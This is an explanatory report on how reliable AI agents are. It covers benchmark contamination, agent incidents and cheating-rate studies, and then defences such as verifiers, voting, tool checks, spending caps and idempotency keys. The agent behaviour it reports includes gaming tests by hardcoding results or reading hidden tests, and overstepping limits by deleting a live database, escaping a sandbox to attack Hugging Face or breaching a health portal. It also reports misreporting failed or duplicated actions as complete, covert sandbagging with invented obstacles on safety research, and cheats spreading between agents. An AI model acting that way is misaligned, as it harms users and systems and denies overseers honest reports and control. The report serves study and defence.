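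Tests that are too tidy, or too familiar, have the opposite effect. GDPval is OpenAI's test of professional tasks, and its public tasks are available to anyone who trains a model. Mercor extended it with tasks that it keeps private, and every model it lists scored lower on the extended version:

| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
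| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

The scores may all have fallen because the private tasks are harder, but that less easily explains why Fable 5 went from last place to first. The other four models may have been trained on the public tasks or similar ones. If so, a developer who chose by the public scores would have ruled out the best of the five.

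GDPx is a deliberately hard set of expert tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading. The best model scored only 12% when Kan, Megalaa and Patel introduced the test in early November (*GDPx*, 2026). They chose fields where they expect the strongest models to earn the most money and left out government, property and insurance, so the score is little evidence of how an agent would handle an insurance form. A high overall rank can also hide weakness in a particular field. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first overall later that month, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes it as bad at software engineering.

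An agent's score in a simulated workplace depends partly on how its simulated colleagues behave. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which also tests agents in a simulated organisation, compares how such benchmarks keep their characters reliable. The comparison includes whether the designers measured how often characters departed from their instructions, repeated the runs, or tried real people in the same roles. ORGWorld's characters follow written scripts, which make runs easier to compare but can distort scores in either direction. A simulated colleague who always answers promptly and clearly makes the job easier than it would be in a real office, while one whose script doesn't cover a sensible question may leave a good agent without the information it needs.

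## Agents that cheat, exceed their permission or misreport

Besides making good-faith errors, an agent can reach a goal by a route that nobody allowed. A fixed workflow leaves little room for this, but an agent can take any shortcut that its tools make possible. Researchers call this cheating or reward hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found it in every model it tested, though AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* uses "cheating" without necessarily implying an intention to deceive.

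### Why agents leave the permitted route

Much of the tendency probably comes from training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, and a program with the expected answers written into it can pass the same tests and earn the same reward as one that works. The US standards agency NIST explains that developers have to design training tasks carefully, or models may settle on unintended solutions that score well.

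A simplified calculation suggests why this is harder to prevent on difficult tasks. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability *s* and then earns a reward of 1. A shortcut earns the same reward unless the developer catches it, which happens with probability *d* and brings a penalty *L*. On average, the shortcut earns more than the honest attempt if

(1 − *d*) − *dL* > *s*, or *d* < (1 − *s*) / (1 + *L*).

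If the penalty is as large as the reward, the developer has to catch more than 5% of shortcuts to discourage them on tasks that the model can solve 90% of the time, and more than 45% on tasks that it can solve 10% of the time. The same training could therefore remove cheating from easy tasks and encourage it on hard ones.

Persistence can also lead agents to break rules. Developers want an agent to try something else after a failure so that it can repair its mistakes, but if it keeps going after the permitted approaches have run out, only forbidden ones are left. AISI once gave a model a cybersecurity task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

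Instructions also leave gaps. The shop's policy allows one return or exchange per order, but it may not state that the agent mustn't pay out the same sum as store credit. An employee would understand this without being told. But better instructions would help only up to a point. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, points out that agents sometimes ignore explicit instructions not to cheat, even while referring to them in their written reasoning.

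### Cheating, overreach and false reports

An agent cheats when it passes a check without doing the work the check is supposed to confirm. It exceeds its permission when it does something nobody authorised, even if this achieves the user's goal. It misreports when it gives a false account of what it did or of the result.

The shop's agent would be cheating if it marked difficult requests as resolved because the manager's dashboard counts only open ones. It would be exceeding its permission if the return tool refused a second return and it instead gave the customer store credit meant for late parcels. It would be misreporting if a refund failed and it told the customer that the money was on its way. Satisfaction surveys are a poor way to find agents that exceed their permission, because the customer who received the store credit might be happy with it.

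An agent can overreach and deceive the user in a single run. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases with elements of both, and five in which the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. The agent did not effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs in any of these cases, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

Ordinary users seem to complain more often about overreach than about cheating. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports from public posts, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. About 43% involve an overeager agent, 17% a destructive action and 6% reward hacking. Nearly 80% describe negligible or minor harm, and 3.4% describe severe harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and they don't show how many runs went well.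 They probably also understate cheating, because users notice a deleted folder sooner than a made-up result.

### Three incidents

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, whose service builds software from a description. The agent deleted his live database even though he had told it not to make any more changes without permission. By Lemkin's account, it then told him that he could not restore the data, which turned out to be wrong. That statement may have been only a bad guess, but a confident wrong answer harms a user who has to decide what to do next as much as a lie would.

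A year later, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. METR investigated the case in August 2026 and found that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. California has since sued OpenAI over the break-in.

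In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay is a separate problem, because a system's owner can't look for damage from a breach it doesn't know about.

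### How cheating distorts test results

Cheating can affect how well an evaluation measures a model, as METR's June 2026 tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in its standard harness. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

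METR normally counts such runs as failures. It also tried counting them as successes and leaving them out, and the time horizon changed enormously:

| Treatment of cheating runs | What it implies about an honest attempt | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | It would have failed | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | It would have gone like the other runs | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | It would have succeeded | Over 270 hours |

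None of the three assumptions is safe. A model may cheat on a task it could have solved honestly, so 11.3 hours could be too low, but it may also cheat because it is stuck. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, and the resulting 95% interval was 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result.

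METR could work out three estimates only because it had looked for cheating. Many benchmarks record just the final score. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for 21,730 runs. They used a language model to search 1,634 logs of the agents' actions, from three of the benchmarks, for shortcuts, broken instructions and other behaviour, and checked a sample of its findings by hand.

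AssistantBench, one of the three, gives agents questions that require web research. In eight cases, an agent found the benchmark's answers online. NIST calls this "solution contamination" because the agent uses information it would not have in the situation the test is meant to imitate. On CORE-Bench and on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, several agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

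The logs also contained failures that a score cannot distinguish. An agent gets zero whether it declines to answer or leaks the user's credit card details while attempting the task. Some agents booking flights paid with the wrong card. Kapoor and colleagues also found a score that was inflated through no fault of the agent, because one harness for τ-bench had included real test examples in its instructions. They discovered this only after paying for the runs, and dropped the harness from their results. The models are now old, but scores still don't distinguish between harmless and harmful failures.

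AISI used a similar method on its cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the cheating rates for 475 runs of each model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The differences between the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. AISI regards all its rates as lower bounds because the model that reads the logs can miss cheating. Asking the agents could not replace reading the logs, because they did not reliably admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

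### Gray Swan's comparison of 20 models

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for a wider range of models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, according to Faisal, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Gray Swan counts a run as cheating if the agent tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary, so the rate combines cheating with overreach. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

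| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be due to chance, but the order of models with similar scores is uncertain. The margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average over 25 scenarios can also hide large differences between them. GPT-6.2 Astra would score 0.8% if it cheated in one run in five in a single scenario and never in the other 24. A developer whose task resembled that scenario would see a rate of 20%.

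Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. It pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The scenarios presumably all contain a shortcut, so the rates are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often an agent will cheat in ordinary use.

Even a low rate of cheating can be a problem for a large team of agents. If 100 agents each cheat independently with a probability of 0.8%, the chance that at least one cheats is 55%. At 4.1%, it is over 98%. Other agents may then copy the cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models, in which agents could read their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a cheat that was accepted.

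Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents still cheated. The habit also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. That 32% is already high, perhaps because of how Vaid set the task. In the first round, where a third of agents cheated without any example to follow, the instructions had said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, which an agent could read as permission to aim for the tests alone. But real instructions are often just as loose, and a bad example can spread in the same way when a harness lets sub-agents read each other's work.

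### Tests of staying within the authorised task

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether an agent stays within its task when the task is very hard or impossible. The test used some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the benchmark the agents had been taking, in which an agent proves it has succeeded by finding a hidden piece of text. OpenAI hid a second such text in the software around the test, where the agent was not supposed to look. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did so in none.

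That is a very large improvement, but other comparisons of the two models are less clear:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: going beyond the authorised target | 48.2% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI: misbehaviour on computer tasks chosen to provoke it | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| OpenAI: misleading claims about its own abilities | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| OpenAI: serious flags in over 54,000 simulated programming tasks | Baseline | About half as many |
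| AISI: unauthorised attacks in simulated cybersecurity tests | Lower rate | Higher rate |

The simulated programming tasks in the fourth row come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and resemble everyday work more closely than the first test does. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, adds that less serious flags were almost exactly as common in both models. The post suggests that OpenAI may have trained away the specific behaviour that caused the Hugging Face attack without removing the underlying tendency.

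Another objection in the post is that the first test is easy to recognise as a test. In at least half of its runs, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning mentioned how it would be graded. But the post's own figures weaken this objection, because GPT-5.6 Sol considered its grading in nearly every run and still went for the second text about half the time. Awareness of the test may explain part of the difference between the two models, but something else must also have changed.

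The last row is the hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's result. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which a language model simulated the whole environment, so the agent's actions had no real effect. With its cybersecurity filters switched off, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or the older GPT-5.5. The LessWrong post gives a rate of up to 12% when the instructions left it unclear whether the agent could use the internet. Both results may well be right, because the forbidden target in OpenAI's test was part of the test software, while the agent in AISI's test had to judge for itself what it was allowed to do.

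OpenAI's later findings also show that a newer model can be worse than one that tested well. After internal safety tests, the company shelved the next model in the line, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), quoted the company's safety chief as saying that the model fell short of its standards. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

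In November, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, about GPT-6 Astra. On matched programming tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when the instructions described the work as AI capabilities research, but only about 10% when they described it as safety research. It did not say that it was holding back, and staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The drop was associated with ethical doubts about work such as teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI concedes that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no such gap. Astra was therefore worse than Sol at handing in honest work, even though it never left its authorised target, and a test of overreach could not have revealed this.

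### Whether better models cure the problem

Newer models from the same company often cheat less. On Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Greater capability doesn't seem to be the cause, though. AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol was among the most capable models of its time and had the highest cheating rate METR had detected. Developers therefore can't assume that a more capable model will cheat less.

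Another reason for caution is that models may cheat more as tasks get harder. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that offered chances to cheat, such as skipping a verification step or reading the answer from nearby files. Models that hardly ever cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* suggests that training suppresses cheating only as long as the model can solve the task honestly. This fits the calculation about catching shortcuts. If so, a more capable model will cheat less on today's tasks because it can solve them, but may start again when users give it harder ones.

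OpenAI has some evidence against this. It gave GPT-6 Astra tasks that the model could complete only by getting around an automatic reviewer's refusal, and made the reviewer easy to evade, but the model never tried to. This is encouraging, but the test covers only one kind of boundary, and even 300 runs without a violation would rule out only violation rates above 1%.

AISI points out that more capable models could also find methods that are harder to detect and do more damage, so the risk can increase even if the rate of violations stays the same. The model that tried to reach AISI's systems failed because AISI had secured them well, but a stronger model might have succeeded.

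A falling cheating rate is also ambiguous, because an agent that cheats undetected gets the same score as one that never cheats. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI would notice more dangerous tendencies too. If future models show much less misbehaviour, METR could become more worried, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. Developers can at least make the test harder to pass by accident. They can include some tasks that an agent cannot complete honestly, leave a forbidden shortcut within reach, and compare the agent's final report with the log of what it did.

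## Checks, repeated attempts and limits that raise reliability

Comparing an agent's report with its log can expose a bad result, but developers would rather stop it before it reaches anyone. They can check each result and have the agent try again if it fails, choose the most common result from several attempts, or restrict what the agent can do. Companies that train models can also try to make them more consistent.

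Checks and repeated attempts could make agents much more reliable. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, running each task 20 times. Kimi K3 completed 94% of the tasks at least once, but only 18% in all 20 runs. Software that could recognise a successful run and undo the effects of failed ones would let the same model complete 94% of the tasks within 20 attempts.

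### Retrying until a verifier accepts

A verifier is a test, program, model or person that accepts or rejects a result. The simplest way to use one is to run the agent again until the verifier accepts. Suppose each attempt is right with probability *p*, and the verifier accepts right results at a rate *t* and wrong ones at a rate *f*. An accepted result is then right with probability

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

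If the agent is right 70% of the time, and the verifier accepts 95% of right results and 10% of wrong ones, then 0.665/0.695, or 96%, of accepted results are right. *Odds Law* (2026) states the same rule as multiplying the odds of being right by *t*/*f*, where *t* is the share of right results the verifier accepts and *f* is the share of wrong ones. Here, acceptance raises the odds from 7:3 to about 22:1.

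The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. Retrying makes it more likely that the agent ends up with an accepted result, but that result is as likely to be wrong as if the verifier had accepted the first attempt. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of ending with a right result after at most *N* attempts. If *s* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* is the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt, it is

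(*pt*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ).

In the example this rises from 67% with one attempt to 93% with three, and then levels off at 96%.

All this assumes that every request is equally hard. Suppose instead that the agent always gets 70% of requests right and never the other 30%. Its average is the same, but retrying now does harm, because the right results come in early and the impossible requests get one chance after another to slip past the verifier:

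| Attempts allowed | Accepted results that are right, if all requests are equally hard | Accepted results that are right, if 30% of requests are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 96% |
| 3 | 96% | 90% |
| 10 | 96% | 78% |
| No limit | 96% | 70% |

Real tasks are often closer to the right-hand column. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write short programs until one passed a benchmark's tests, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on it. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so programs that passed later came mostly from hard tasks and were more often wrong. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in this part of the study, even if computing is free. Some weak models could not match GPT-4o with any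 number of retries, because their accepted programs were wrong more often than GPT-4o's first attempts. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), people rechecked accepted answers to mathematical reasoning problems and also found more errors among those that had taken many attempts.

Switching to a better model also changes the verifier's error rate. Iyengar compared 17 models on the same kind of programming task. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but they look more like correct work. If an upgrade raised *p* from 70% to 90% and *f* from 10% to 31%, the share of accepted results that are right would rise only from 95.7% to 96.5%. A developer who changes the model therefore has to measure the verifier's error rate again.

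Verifiers also reject good work, which matters most when there is no second attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, an agent fixed 32.5% with one attempt each. In Iyengar's analysis, that fell to 25.1% when a language model reviewed the fixes and discarded those it rated doubtful. A shop might accept losing some good results when it automates refunds, since an employee can deal with a rejected refund, while a wrongly approved one costs money.

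A verifier of the same quality is much more useful inside a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 37% of hundred-step tasks. If the verifier checks every step and the agent repeats the rejected ones, only about one accepted step in 940 is wrong, and the agent completes 90% of these tasks. By the formula in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026), each step takes an average of 1/*s* model calls, where *s* is the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt. This is about 1.06 here, so the agent makes 6% more model calls, in addition to the checks. But the verifier must be able to judge a single step, and the agent must be able to repeat a step without doing damage.

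### Voting and shared errors

Voting works without a verifier. If three independent attempts are each right 90% of the time, at least two of them are right with probability

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97%.

Five attempts give 99% if their errors are independent. If instead half of the errors come from questions that every attempt gets wrong, and only the other half are independent, three votes give 94% and no number of votes can give more than 95%.

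Language models share many of their errors, even when they come from different companies. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. On 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), every model was wrong, so neither a vote among these models nor software that picks the best model for each problem could exceed 94.8% accuracy. A calculation based on how often pairs of models fail together predicted that all the models would fail on only 2.3% of problems, so a developer who looks only at pairs will expect too much from a vote. The 5.2% estimate is based on just 17 problems, so the true rate is uncertain (3% to 8%).

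A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. But when models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the right answer was often outvoted.

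The same problem affects panels of models that act as verifiers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures how many independent votes a panel is worth. With *k* judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the number is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

Nine AI judges from seven model families had a correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never all have agreed on a wrong answer. The judges were deciding how one sentence relates to another, a task on which people also disagree, so the correlation could be lower for questions with clearer answers.

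Extra votes still help on some tasks. In Iyengar's tests, using nine calls to randomly chosen AI judges instead of one raised the share of right results on difficult science questions by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points. On mathematics problems it made almost no difference, because a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. Choosing models that fail in different ways also helps a little. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups chosen for diversity gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks than other groups of equal ability. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the difference was about one wrong answer in a hundred.

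Voting among repeated answers has to happen before an agent does anything that affects the outside world. For example, a shop can ask the model three times which items to return, compare the order and item numbers in the answers, and then issue one refund.

### A million steps without an error

The most striking success of voting is MAKER, which *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves, and MAKER made all of them correctly.

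The system has three parts. The first splits the task into single moves, with one model call for each. The model receives a written strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. It does not receive the rest of the history, so old mistakes cannot mislead it.

The second is a voting rule. The harness keeps asking for the same move until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability *p*, and all its wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

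1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

At an error rate of one in a thousand, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of completing all the moves without a mistake, and a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer would need a lead one vote larger.

The third part, "red-flagging", throws away any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Meyerson and colleagues found that the model's reasoning had often gone wrong in such answers. Early in the full run, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain. Discarding the flagged answers removed many of these cases, though one move still took 18 rounds.

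With a lead of three, MAKER needed at least three calls per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. At a tenth of a cent per call, that would be about $3,100. Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model, after estimating what a complete solution would cost with several models. More advanced reasoning models would have cost thousands of dollars more, even if they never made a mistake. Assigning more moves to each call would also have cost more, because two longer answers rarely match in full. The expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

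MAKER is a fixed workflow, not an agent. People wrote the strategy and divided the task into moves in advance, and the harness controlled what came next and when to stop. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether models can carry out a very long procedure, separately from whether models can devise one. The puzzle also suits voting unusually well, because the strategy allows only one right move in each position, software can check whether two answers match, and a wrong vote has no effect outside the system. A customer's request for the better of a return and an exchange has none of these advantages. Meyerson and colleagues also had models divide up the task and vote on the division in early experiments on multiplying large numbers, but this is still far from open-ended work.

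### Limits that software enforces

Checks and votes make a wrong result less likely. A limit in the software rules out certain actions altogether, whatever the model decides.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, measured what such limits add in the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The tools in these tasks carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error. Reddy and colleagues put four checks in front of the tools. Each check is ordinary code that reads the proposed call and the database, then allows the call or refuses it with a reason.

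With Reddy and colleagues' checks, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the share of tasks it completed in all of five runs rose from 8% to 26%. The stronger GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though that gain could be from 0.4 to 21 percentage points. They developed the checks using the same tasks they tested them on, so the gains might be smaller on new tasks.

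Nearly all of the gain came from a check on whether a booking could be cancelled, which blocked 161 calls and was right every time. A check on baggage blocked 42 calls, of which 40 were legitimate. Developers therefore have to test these checks as carefully as they test the agent. On retail tasks, where the tools already enforced the rules, extra checks didn't help. An agent may also fail to find a permitted alternative after a check blocks its call. In one airline task, the same check blocked the agent repeatedly, and the agent failed all five attempts.

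Narrow permissions limit what the agent can reach. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes several levels at which developers can set them: the tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs a given tool, the arguments it may use, the data it gets back, and the authority it can pass on to sub-agents. In the shop, the harness can take the customer's number from her login, so the model cannot specify another customer's order. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that agents typically have access to all their tools, even when the task doesn't require them. This is partly because the agent chooses its own steps, so nobody knows beforehand which tools it will need.

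Spending caps limit losses even if the developer doesn't know the model's error rate. If the payment system refuses any refund above $200 and stops at $5,000 a day, a faulty agent can pay out at most $5,000 before someone looks at it in the morning. The cap has to cover all runs together, because a hundred agents with separate caps could spend a hundred times as much.

A trial run shows what a call would do without doing it. The return tool could report "one bottle, $54.04, no further returns possible" and wait for approval. This gives the customer or a program exact details to check, but it doesn't help if neither checks them.

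Developers can also make some actions reversible, for example by holding a refund for an hour so that it can be cancelled before it is paid. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), sent to a US government centre for AI standards, calls undo mechanisms especially important where no person reviews an agent's output before it takes effect. Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email that the customer has already read.

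### Interrupted calls and saved state

A retry can do harm when the first attempt worked but the agent doesn't know it. Suppose the agent requests a $54.04 refund and the connection times out. The request may have failed, or the payment service may have paid the refund and only its reply was lost. If the agent tries again without checking, the customer may receive $108.08.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models in 25,930 simulated runs with faults of this kind. When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, repeated the action in 0.5% of cases, because they first checked whether it had gone through. When the original request was still on its way, this check found nothing, so the models sent a second request and caused a duplicate in 56% of cases. When the network itself delivered a request twice, duplicates occurred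 in 74% of cases. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action.

Better models can't fully prevent duplicate actions. Li proves that if a request can arrive arbitrarily late, an agent that always completes the task by checking and retrying will sometimes act twice. Payment systems usually address this with an idempotency key, a unique label attached to the request. If the service receives the same label again, it returns the first result without repeating the action. When every tool accepted such keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates happened because the agent left the key off the first request or changed it on the second.

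The harness should therefore create one key per intended action and reuse it for retries. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) builds this into the tools, which store each result for 24 hours and return it if the call is repeated. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key from the agent, the action, its details and a time window. A retry in the next window would get a new key, so the window has to be longer than any plausible delay.

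Saved state protects a run against crashes. The harness records each completed call, so after a crash at step 80 the agent can continue from there instead of starting again. Restoring an earlier state is risky if the agent has since acted, for example by making a payment, because the restored state won't include that action. AgentRewind, a system that Li describes, restores the agent's context and files but reads the results of outside calls from its log instead of repeating the calls.

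For the refund agent, these limits would work as follows:

| What goes wrong | What stops it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The agent requests a second return on the same order | The return tool refuses | The agent may keep trying |
| It skips the confirmation | The tool pays only after the customer presses a button that shows the items and the amount | She may press it without reading |
| It gives store credit to get round a refusal | The agent has no tool for store credit | An employee has to handle genuine cases |
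| It refunds the wrong amount | The tool takes the price from the order, and a cap limits the total | The agent can still pick the wrong item |
| It repeats a refund after a timeout | The harness reuses the same key | The payment service has to support keys |
| A crash interrupts the run after the payment | The harness continues from the saved state | The log has to include the payment |
| It announces a refund that failed | Code writes the payment notice from the payment record | The agent can make other false statements |
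| It returns the bottle before comparing the savings | A one-hour hold allows a reversal | Somebody has to notice in time |

With the button, software no longer has to interpret whether the customer's reply meant yes, which looked hard to do in code. But none of these limits makes the agent recommend the better deal.

### Training for consistency and calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning already makes models more consistent to some extent, because it strengthens whatever behavior led to success. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that it usually raises the success rate of a single attempt but can lower pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, because the model settles on its best approach and stops trying unlikely ones that occasionally work. But this loss isn't inevitable. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), several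 small models trained this way on tasks with many steps beat their untrained versions at pass@k as well.

Developers can train calibrated confidence more directly. They ask the model for its confidence *c* that it succeeded, and subtract the squared error used in the Brier score from its reward as a penalty. If the model's true chance of success is *p*, the average penalty is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*²,

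which is smallest when *c* = *p*. The model then does best by reporting its true chance. It can lower the penalty further by improving its discrimination, that is, by learning to tell its successes from its failures.

In March 2026, Princeton University suggested that recent models had improved in calibration and safety but not in consistency and discrimination because companies had so far optimised only for the first two. GPT-5.5, released a month later, only partly fits this explanation, since its discrimination on the airline tasks was better than GPT-5.2's.

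Chance may also affect whether a model admits failure. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) repeated the same reinforcement learning several times and found that the resulting models differed far more in whether they admitted failure than in how well they did the task. Penalising a model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed answers reduced the differences. The penalty lowered performance in the smallest models and raised it slightly in larger ones. A new version of a model may therefore be more capable but less likely to admit failure, so developers have to test for both.

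Training can also support the limits in the harness. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes training agents to use the least powerful tool that will do the job, tolerate temporary errors, and ask for more access only as a last resort. An agent trained this way should run into its limits less often, but a developer would still need them for when it does.

### When there is no good verifier

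Retrying works only with a verifier that is accurate and takes little compute to run. Most reinforcement learning needs one too, because the verifier supplies the reward. The best verifiers are proof checkers, which never accept a wrong proof. Program tests are next best, but they cover only the cases somebody thought of. *Grading the Graders* (2026) explains that checking a sample of cases, however large, can show that a result is wrong but cannot certify that it is right.

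High reliability requires a verifier that rarely accepts wrong results. To raise an agent from 70% to 99%, a verifier that accepts 95% of right results can accept at most 2.2% of wrong ones. For 99.9%, the limit is 0.22%. To show with 95% confidence that a verifier meets the 0.22% limit, a developer needs to test it on about 1,350 wrong results, and it has to reject all of them. These results should come from the model the developer plans to use, since another model's mistakes may be easier to spot. Asking the same AI judge again can't replace this test. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a judge's repeated agreement with itself doesn't show that it can tell right from wrong.

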